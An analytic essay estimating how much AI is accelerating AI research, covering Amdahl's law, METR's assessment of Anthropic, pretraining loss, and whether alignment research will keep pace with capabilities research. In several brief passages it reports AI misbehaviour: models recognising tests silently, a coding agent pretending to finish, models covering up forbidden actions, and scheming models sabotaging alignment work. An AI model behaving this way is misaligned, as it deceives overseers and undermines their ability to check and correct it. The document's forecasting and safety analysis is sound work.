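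### The bottleneck formula

Let s be the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, and k the number of times faster that part becomes. If the project used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − s and the faster part now takes s / k, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. If AI makes 90% of the work 50 times as fast, for example, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.018), or about 8.5. A 100-day project then takes 11.8 days, and people spend ten of those days on the work that AI did not speed up.

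Making the fast part even faster would achieve little, because the project would still take ten days even if that part took no time at all. Extending the same 50-fold gain to 95% of the work would help more, making the whole project about 14.5 times as fast. For the same reason, a large speedup on one task can matter little overall. If a researcher spends 5% of the week optimising training code, doing it 52 times as fast speeds up the whole job by only about 5%.

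The share s is measured in working time before automation, but the time spent on a task is a poor guide to its importance. The researchers Owen interviewed spent little time on planning but thought it decided whether a project was worth doing. The share also varies between jobs, and between capabilities and alignment research. The bottleneck can also move, as it did at Anthropic, which regards its code review backlog as a case of Amdahl's law.

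### When researchers can change the mix of work

The formula assumes that a project needs the same mix of work after automation as before, but researchers can often change the mix. If a team can code and run an experiment in an hour, it may test 20 variants instead of spending a week arguing about which two to try, replacing some slow work with fast work. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that coding up a single idea used to take a day or more, which discouraged some experiments, and that with AI people now test many more ideas.

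Economists describe this flexibility with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the two kinds of work are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without the other. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. Suppose a researcher used to spend a share β of the time coding, and AI multiplies the code produced per hour by g. If the researcher then divides the time between coding and other work in the best way, output rises by a factor of

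U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0, this becomes the bottleneck formula. At σ = 1 the exponent involves dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches g^β, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

If someone spends half their time coding and now codes eight times as fast, the researcher uplift is 1.8 when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0, 2.8 when it is 1, and 4.5 when it is 2. If 90% of the work goes 50 times as fast, the uplift is 8.5 when σ is 0 and about 34 when it is 1. Even a perfect measurement of coding speed is therefore not enough to determine how much more research people do.

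### Estimating uplift from the amount of code

In July 2026 Kwa, a researcher at METR, found a partial way around this problem by starting from how much code people produce rather than how fast they write it. Anthropic had reported eight times as much merged code per person per day as before 2025. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI gave no help with anything else. In the Cobb-Douglas case, these assumptions give an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

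The amount of code researchers produce is more informative than their coding speed because it reflects how they have rearranged their time. If coding and other work were hard to substitute for each other, researchers would spend less time coding as it got faster, so they could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster. If the two were easy to substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup would produce the same amount of code. Kwa's calculations give nearly the same uplift in both cases.

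| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The results agree so closely partly by coincidence, because the first-order effect of σ disappears when the increase in code is e² (about 7.4), which is close to 8.

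Kwa also concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, because lower values would mean that Anthropic's researchers hardly code any more. At σ = 0, they could not be writing eight times as much code, because even if coding took no time, they could only double the time they spend on everything else, and so would need only twice as much code. The eightfold increase would therefore rule out a strict bottleneck, provided that researchers write only code that advances their research. If judgment is a strict bottleneck, the same figures would instead imply that three-quarters of the code is surplus.

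### From researcher uplift to research acceleration

Researchers who work 2.83 times as fast still share the same chips, so their experiments may have to queue. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a rough allowance for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of research. If compute stays the same, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of about 1.77 (2.83^0.55). Doubling the pace without more compute would require an uplift of about 3.5.

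Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would put the acceleration between about 1.4 and 2.1. He also attributes roughly a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which don't depend on faster research. If only the other two-thirds goes 1.77 times as fast, overall progress goes 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 ≈ 1.5 times as fast.

Compute limits what AI labour can contribute, but it is also growing. Kwa puts its growth at threefold a year, which by itself multiplies the pace of research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would run about 5.1 times as fast, though AI labour would account for a factor of only 2. The formula measures research effort, which will produce less than proportional progress if discoveries become harder to find.

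### Verbose code and code nobody needed

Kwa gives several reasons why eight times as much code may be worth less than it appears. One is that AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with an estimated range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code. In a version of Kwa's model where AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, this adjustment lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

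He doubts that verbosity explains most of the increase. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was about 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that level over the next two quarters. Verbosity could explain this later rise only if the newer models used about three times as many lines for the same work, and they did not seem much wordier than the models before them.

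The extra code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to write code that nobody would have written by hand, such as code to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If AI makes such code more than 20 times as fast to write, but the code is worth only 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code, it could fill a codebase without advancing the research much. People may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

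Other errors would make the estimate too low. Kwa assumed that AI speeds up only coding. If it also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. After weighing all this, he settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold and the case for a high uplift fails. The square-root rule would then give an uplift of about 1.6 and, with compute counted, an acceleration of about 1.3. Rush also questions whose code the average includes. He seems right to me on one point that matters for forecasting, that the choice between 1.3 and 1.77 depends on the quality of code that only Anthropic can inspect.

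### What staff estimate

Employees' own estimates are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI models. The estimate covers only projects they would have worked on anyway, a condition meant to exclude code nobody needed. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

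Greenblatt's estimate, written for Redwood Research in April, was much lower. He guessed that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees work 1.55 times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. He suspected that well-informed employees would also say something closer to 1.5 than 4. Part of the disagreement may come from how people interpret the question. Someone who would need four weeks to repeat last week's work without AI can truthfully answer "four times". But without AI that person would have chosen different work, and might still have produced much more than a quarter of the week's value.

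The same exchange exposed a disagreement about how much compute limits research. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt estimates about 5, and says the model of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, implies about 8. Under Greenblatt's formula, 40 would be right only if the exponent on labour were about 0.25 instead of 0.55, which would mean compute limits research far more than he believes. He acknowledges that Anthropic may only have meant a score of 40 on its loosely worded survey.

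METR (2026) considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence because they cost little, but a flawed one because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Its own spring survey asked separately about speed and the value of the work. METR was more critical of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, objecting to its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and finding that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research well before automating all of it.

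### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can estimate the pace of progress without relying on surveys by looking at how quickly models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with unusual access to a company's data. From August 12 to October 29, a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and records of compute and staffing. The team also interviewed about 15 employees but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

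Anthropic could refuse requests and redact any nonpublic information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

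The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the later change look larger.

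The shape of the trend is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with only some of the models and found that a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. METR had argued against a jump alone because the newer unreleased models kept up the faster pace. A jump combined with a smaller lasting acceleration is harder to rule out with so few models.

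Taking the redacted evidence into account, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR credited AI with roughly 80% of the acceleration, but this estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

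If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). This is close to Kwa's 1.77, but the agreement is weak evidence because the same calculation gives only 1.3 when it starts from the 1.4 figure. METR's comparison also leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, while Kwa compares the present with a time before coding agents.

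The assessment shows how much individual productivity can differ from the overall pace of research. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

METR used the same access to review Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Because the estimate was so uncertain and so close to the threshold, the public version would have informed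 readers better if it had said "about 2".

### A sharper break in pretraining loss

Training on tasks similar to those in a benchmark affects pretraining loss less than it affects benchmark scores, because the loss is measured before reinforcement learning. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, so it is 0.69 for a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half, and 0 for a perfect predictor.

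In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the models had not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

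A sevenfold change in this slope may overstate how much research has sped up, because the early slope was unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A company that improved its pretraining methods steadily but applied three years of improvements at once would also show a flat line followed by a steep drop.

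gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that something like this happened. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together, and the company had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining during those years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated ideas and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. On this account, ordinary human research could explain the whole break. It is a good explanation of a single drop, and a less good one if loss keeps falling at the new rate after the backlog has run out.

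The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape may be an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. The older models also divided text into tokens differently, which alone can change the loss if OpenAI did not correct for it.

General capability indices show no matching break. In a December 5 note, METR suggested that loss, which measures the prediction of one token at a time, misses differences in how well models use many output tokens, as when they reason at length before answering. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis.

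In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in December. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it excludes reinforcement learning. Loss and benchmark scores each measure part of progress, so the slope of either one is not an adequate measure of the pace of AI research.

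### Whether the remaining work will hold progress back

Anthropic expects the work left to humans to slow AI research only a little. It argues that ideas such as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting direction, which is a small fraction of the work. If that fraction is 5%, the bottleneck formula gives a maximum speed-up of 20 times.

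The argument works only if the fraction stays at 5%. Someone who directs 20 times as many experiments has 20 times as many results to interpret, and may also need to think harder about each choice because compute limits how many large experiments the company can run. Big ideas are rare, but judgment still matters between them, because someone has to notice which breakages deserve attention. Anthropic's next-step study found that models are improving at such choices, but when the researcher had already chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

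Better judgment can also substitute for compute. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments efficiently enough to match the effect of having about 2.3 times the compute. If that held across all research, Greenblatt's formula would give a further speedup of 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45 times, without more chips. So whether AI learns judgment could matter even if compute is what limits research.

Compute could still become the tighter limit. Under Greenblatt's formula, a hundred times the labour with the same chips makes research only about 12.6 times faster, and he trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold. If labour and compute are poor substitutes at larger scales, the gain would be smaller. Anthropic lists chip production, electricity and the connections between chips as possible constraints. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over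 the next year, according to Lorica, though Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

### Four accounts of automation

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split among experts at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants often misunderstood each other because they had different views of how automation proceeds. The report distinguishes four of these views.

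In both the "explosion" and "fizzle" accounts, AI takes over a growing share of the work. In an explosion, each improvement speeds up the next until little human work remains, while in a fizzle, research yields too little to keep the process going. The outcome depends on whether the pace of research grows faster than its difficulty. Suppose each step of progress takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last. If each step also doubles the pace of research, the steps take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75. If each step makes research only 1.2 times as fast, they take 12 months, then 15, then almost 19, even with AI doing all the work.

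In the third account, Amdahl's law, AI automates coding and experiments but never learns to devise new research programmes, so this remaining work limits the pace of research. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it. The bottleneck formula cannot represent this case because it starts from a fixed list of tasks.

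Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance. When a model fails at a task, those who expect fast progress can blame poor software tools and predict that it will soon catch up. When AI automates another task, those who expect slow progress can reply that the task was unusually easy to specify and assess. This reply has gained some support since the workshop, because AI has mostly taken over tasks with quick and reliable checks. METR's assessment has the same limitation, since it measures improvement on well-specified tasks. It is good evidence against the view that automation would barely affect the pace, but it can't show how long the acceleration will last.

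### Forecasts of full automation

Some forecasters expect the remaining work to be automated soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. OpenAI's stated goal is to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In April, Greenblatt's median estimate for when AI would match people across AI research was about five years away, though he said he would cut this to about two and a half if convinced that the fourfold uplift was real.

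Mowshowitz places the present acceleration several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. That was consistent with Greenblatt's model, in which an uplift of 1.55 makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If METR's central estimate is right, Greenblatt was too cautious, even though he is a careful forecaster with an explicit model and was looking only a few months ahead.

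A straight extrapolation could still be wrong. METR found in October that AI systems had yet to carry out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently, although staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some areas. Todd's projection assumes that the last tasks will be automated at about the same rate as the earlier ones, many of which had automatic checks. It also assumes that the list of tasks won't change. By the end of 2027, Claude might lead nearly all the research that Anthropic does today, while the company's researchers work on tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

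## Forecasting alignment research and capabilities research separately

Most forecasts of automated AI research give one figure for the whole field. For example, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI research would go three times as fast by 2029. Experts in the field said 20%, while superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) said 8%. Neither figure shows whether alignment research would keep up with capabilities research.

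*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a 2026 forum post, uses two scenarios to explain why it matters to forecast the two kinds of research separately. In the first, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030, but alignment research doesn't get a similar boost until 2032. By then, models are far more capable and alignment research has fallen well behind. In the second, alignment research gets the boost first, because progress in capabilities depends mostly on more computing power. Researchers then solve the main safety problems before anyone urgently needs the solutions.

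### Why capabilities research might speed up more

Several researchers expect the first future. They argue that AI takes over checkable work first, and that capabilities research contains more of this work while alignment research relies more on fuzzy judgments. They also argue that whatever AI can't take over limits a field's pace, so alignment research would speed up less.

AI's record supports the claim about checkable work. Agents far outscored people on the weak-to-strong problem within days, while the best model was barely better than chance at comparing safety proposals. But this record shows only the order in which AI takes over tasks, not the length of the delay. METR's rating of AI-designed evaluations rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. If models learn fuzzy work only a year or two after checkable work, alignment research will fall behind for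 a while and then catch up in speed. The danger depends on how much more capable models become in the meantime.

The claim that capabilities research is easier to check also looks sound, partly because even its vaguest tasks eventually have measurable effects. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of a document about a company's culture, whose quality nobody can grade directly but might show up in the company's profits. Similarly, a good research idea is hard to recognise but should eventually raise benchmark scores. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research suggests that revenue, and later the world's production of chips and electricity, could serve as objective measures of capabilities.

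Revenue is a poor guide to individual research decisions, though, because it also depends on prices, salespeople and competitors. A company that changed forty things about a model can't tell from its sales which of them helped. But revenue can expose a large mistake. If a company has fooled itself with misleading benchmarks, its customers will notice that the model is no better. They will also notice some alignment failures, such as a coding agent that pretends to have finished. The market therefore gives alignment researchers some feedback too, but none about a model that behaves well until it can do serious harm.

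It is less certain how heavily alignment research relies on fuzzy judgment compared with capabilities research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are particularly common in alignment research because researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. This is a good reason to expect a difference, but nobody has counted how many hours each field spends on fuzzy work.

The mix of tasks in alignment research may also change over time. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an early stage of automation in which agents improve scores and build test environments, while people choose the targets and write the safety assessment. In the later stage they imagine, agents invent the measures and the research programmes, and people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. More capable models also have more ways to misbehave, so researchers have to test for more things. A forecast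 based on today's mix of tasks could be too optimistic about alignment.

The work that agents can't do slows research less when researchers can replace it with work that agents can do. A capabilities team that is unsure which of 20 ideas is best can have agents try them all. An alignment team can do the same when it has a reliable score, but running a test 20 times won't establish whether it measures honesty. The remaining work therefore probably limits alignment research more. Kwa's evidence that Anthropic's researchers can rearrange their work comes from the whole company's code, so it can't show whether the two fields differ.

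### Alignment work that has a score

Much alignment research is empirical, and researchers can sometimes score even work that seems to depend on interpretation. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to understand a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers that nobody can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe these numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The score depends on how close the reconstruction is to the original numbers, so training requires no human ratings.

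The score doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, so the researchers had to check this separately. The descriptions became more informative during training on all three models the researchers tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and other methods supported this finding. Agents that used the descriptions were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

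According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company has automated other safety work with a measurable target, including work to find weaknesses in its safeguards, where it met its goal about three months early. These examples weaken the claim that alignment research mostly can't be checked. But in the work on internal activity, the score guided only the training. People still had to choose the further checks, and those checks can't establish that a description includes everything an auditor needs to know.

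### Whether capabilities measures are any better

Capabilities research has measurement problems of its own, as a recent dispute about perplexity illustrates. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

In November Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts tokens better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

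Kaplan replied in December that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning if they used it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of the first problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference.

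*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme way to game perplexity as a measure. A company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, and since −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, its perplexity would be infinite, ranking it among the worst models ever built. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but Larsen and colleagues worry about subtler ones, such as changing how the model divides text into tokens.

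These criticisms only slightly weaken the case for a difference between the fields. A company that wants to stay under a limit has a reason to make its model look worse than it is, but a team using loss to choose between two training methods does not. Although loss did not show the improvement in o3, other measures did. Alignment researchers can also use several measures, but a model that recognises tests could skew them all in the same direction.

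Capabilities researchers also need judgment to decide which ideas deserve an expensive training run. This should slow automation in their field too, though perhaps less than in alignment research. Models have done much better on TasteVal, which measures the results of their choices, than on TASTE, which doesn't. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but their results fit the view that judgment is easier to automate when somebody can test it.

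### The cost of experiments

The need for computing power is a stronger reason to doubt that capabilities research will speed up more than alignment research. Testing a change to pretraining may require a large run, whereas testing how a finished model behaves often takes only hours. If capabilities teams are waiting for chips, adding AI workers will help them less than it helps alignment teams.

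So far, compute has not prevented a large acceleration at Anthropic, as Davidson argued from METR's assessment. Some alignment research also needs expensive models. One of the agents' weak-to-strong methods worked on small models but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4, which the team could discover only by testing at production scale. So alignment research has an advantage here, but a smaller one than the low cost of its small experiments suggests.

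Capabilities researchers may also have to wait longer for results as models improve. A commenter on the forum post points out that the obvious way to find out whether a model can do week-long tasks is to give it some and wait. Researchers would have to speed up such tests or find a quicker substitute. The commenter makes exceptions for work on training efficiency, which can keep the model's abilities the same and measure only the cost, and for pretraining research, which already has perplexity as a quick substitute.

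The commenter thinks many alignment tests will remain shorter. That could help alignment research, but only if the short tests are informative.

### Ten research areas compared

The forum post tries to combine these considerations into a forecast. Its author chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher rating means that the factor makes a large speed-up from AI more likely. The author then averaged these ratings with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving the human ratings five-eighths of the weight.

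The two factors with the largest weights in the overall score are the quality of feedback (2.5) and how far progress depends on labour rather than compute (2.5). The other factors are reliance on routine engineering rather than new insight (1.5), task length (1.0), companies' incentive to automate the area (0.5), the risk that scheming models would sabotage the work (0.4), and the availability of training data (0.2).

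| Research area | Field | Feedback | Labour rather than compute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
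| AI control (getting safe work from models that may be misaligned) | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. The resulting forecast is that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. Pretraining is the exception because it depends heavily on compute.

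The two most important factors nearly cancel out in the averages. Capabilities research gains 1.18 points over alignment research from better feedback but loses 1.05 because it needs more compute. The other five factors add 1.11 points to its lead, mainly through routine engineering (0.38), scheming risk (0.34) and commercial incentives (0.30). The two averages would be equal if compute had a weight of about 5.4 instead of 2.5, so someone who considers compute the main bottleneck could accept every rating in the table and still reach a different conclusion.

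The author spent about a week on the analysis, is uncertain about both the weights and the ratings, and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. Removing scheming risk would still leave a gap of about 0.94 points, so the result doesn't depend on models trying to sabotage alignment research. The scores indicate an order, not speeds, so a lead of 1.24 points could mean a delay of months or years.

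According to OpenAI's recent figures, its pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, which is a reason for caution about the low score for pretraining. A backlog of human research may explain much of this speedup, so it doesn't refute the score, but it does show that progress in an area can jump even when compute is a serious constraint.

Averaging also hides differences within each field. Ben West suggested in the comments that some research benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. AI control researchers can learn from thousands of examples of an agent inserting a security flaw, even if the flaws would fool only amateurs. Thousands of mediocre ideas for improving pretraining would probably be much less useful. This factor may make AI control easier to automate than its overall score suggests, even though it belongs to the slower field.

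### Using empirical work to automate conceptual work

Carlsmith proposes a way for alignment research to overcome its worst bottleneck. He compares the ability of a developer's most powerful system with the highest level of ability the developer knows how to make safe. AI labour can raise both, and the developer is in danger when the first exceeds the second.

His plan is to automate empirical alignment research first, since people can judge it by its results. Agents would quickly propose and run experiments, which people would evaluate with help from other AI systems. Conceptual research is hard to automate because people struggle to tell whether it is good, and the agents could then work on that problem.

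Researchers can study much of that problem by experiment. They could insert deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether an oversight method helps people find them. They could ask a model to predict what will happen in a simulated civilisation, then run the simulation to check. They could also train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones, to learn when a skill carries over to work that nobody has graded. Carlsmith thinks most of the work needed to automate conceptual research may be empirical in this way.

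The plan depends on models not deliberately distorting the experiments. The developer also has to complete the empirical stage before capabilities research gets too far ahead.

One commenter objected that ordinary science already depends heavily on conceptual thinking. The commenter had come across two figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would confirm both results. The commenter attributed the discrepancy to a hidden assumption about what one experiment measured. That experiment had probably timed how fast the neurotransmitters leave the gap between two nerve cells, which can happen before the cells reabsorb them.

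Carlsmith replied that the explanation doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because, although it took conceptual thought, an experiment can probably test it once somebody has suggested it. The commenter answered that this works only for ideas somebody has suggested. If an AI system points out a flaw in a paper, people can usually check whether the flaw is real, but they have no similar way to check a report that nothing important is missing.

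This is a serious problem for the plan, because a safety assessment is reliable only if it misses nothing important. Planting mistakes, as Carlsmith suggests, can't show how often a reviewer misses kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Carlsmith answers that the same difficulty affects biology and capabilities research, so companies will have commercial reasons to overcome it. That seems right for the research those companies want to sell, but the solution might not arrive in time for alignment. Carlsmith also accepts that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

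### A shift in interpretability

Some alignment teams are already moving towards work with quicker results. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable components and describing how those components interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on December 3 that the team now focuses more on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

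Fully explaining a model's internal activity has proved difficult, but translating it into text is going better. Anthropic now uses such translation tools in its production monitors, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Lindsey explains that the team made the change because the company needs better ways to catch and investigate misbehaviour now, not to automate its research. The need arises partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

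Even so, the change probably makes more of the team's work suitable for agents. Researchers can score a monitor by how much known misbehaviour it catches, but have no agreed test for a complete explanation of a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress by experiment.

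Forecasters can easily misread this kind of change. If a team replaces half of its hard tasks with measurable ones, AI can take over more of the team's work even if AI hasn't improved. Progress on the new tasks may be exactly what safety requires. But if developers later need the full explanation to judge a much more capable model, they will still have to do the difficult work. Forecasters should therefore state whether they expect AI to get better at the old tasks or researchers to choose different ones.

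### An illustrative forecast for two fields

An example with invented numbers shows how much the share of automatable work matters. Suppose AI makes every task it can take over 20 times as fast. Suppose also that these tasks fill 90% of the working time in capabilities research and 60% in alignment research. The bottleneck formula then gives

capabilities research: 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 20) ≈ 6.9

alignment research: 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 20) ≈ 2.3

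Capabilities research would speed up about three times as much, although AI is equally fast at the automated tasks in both fields. If alignment researchers raised the automated share of their work from 60% to 80%, alignment research would become 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 20), or about 4.2, times as fast. Carlsmith's plan would have this kind of effect if it worked.

Changing the other assumptions shows which ones drive the gap.

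| Assumptions | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Alignment share raised to 80% | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Automated tasks take no time at all | 10 | 2.5 |
| Fast work can partly replace slow work in both fields (elasticity of 1) | 14.8 | 6.0 |
| Compute limits capabilities research only | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Compute limits capabilities research only, and alignment share raised to 80% | 2.9 | 4.2 |

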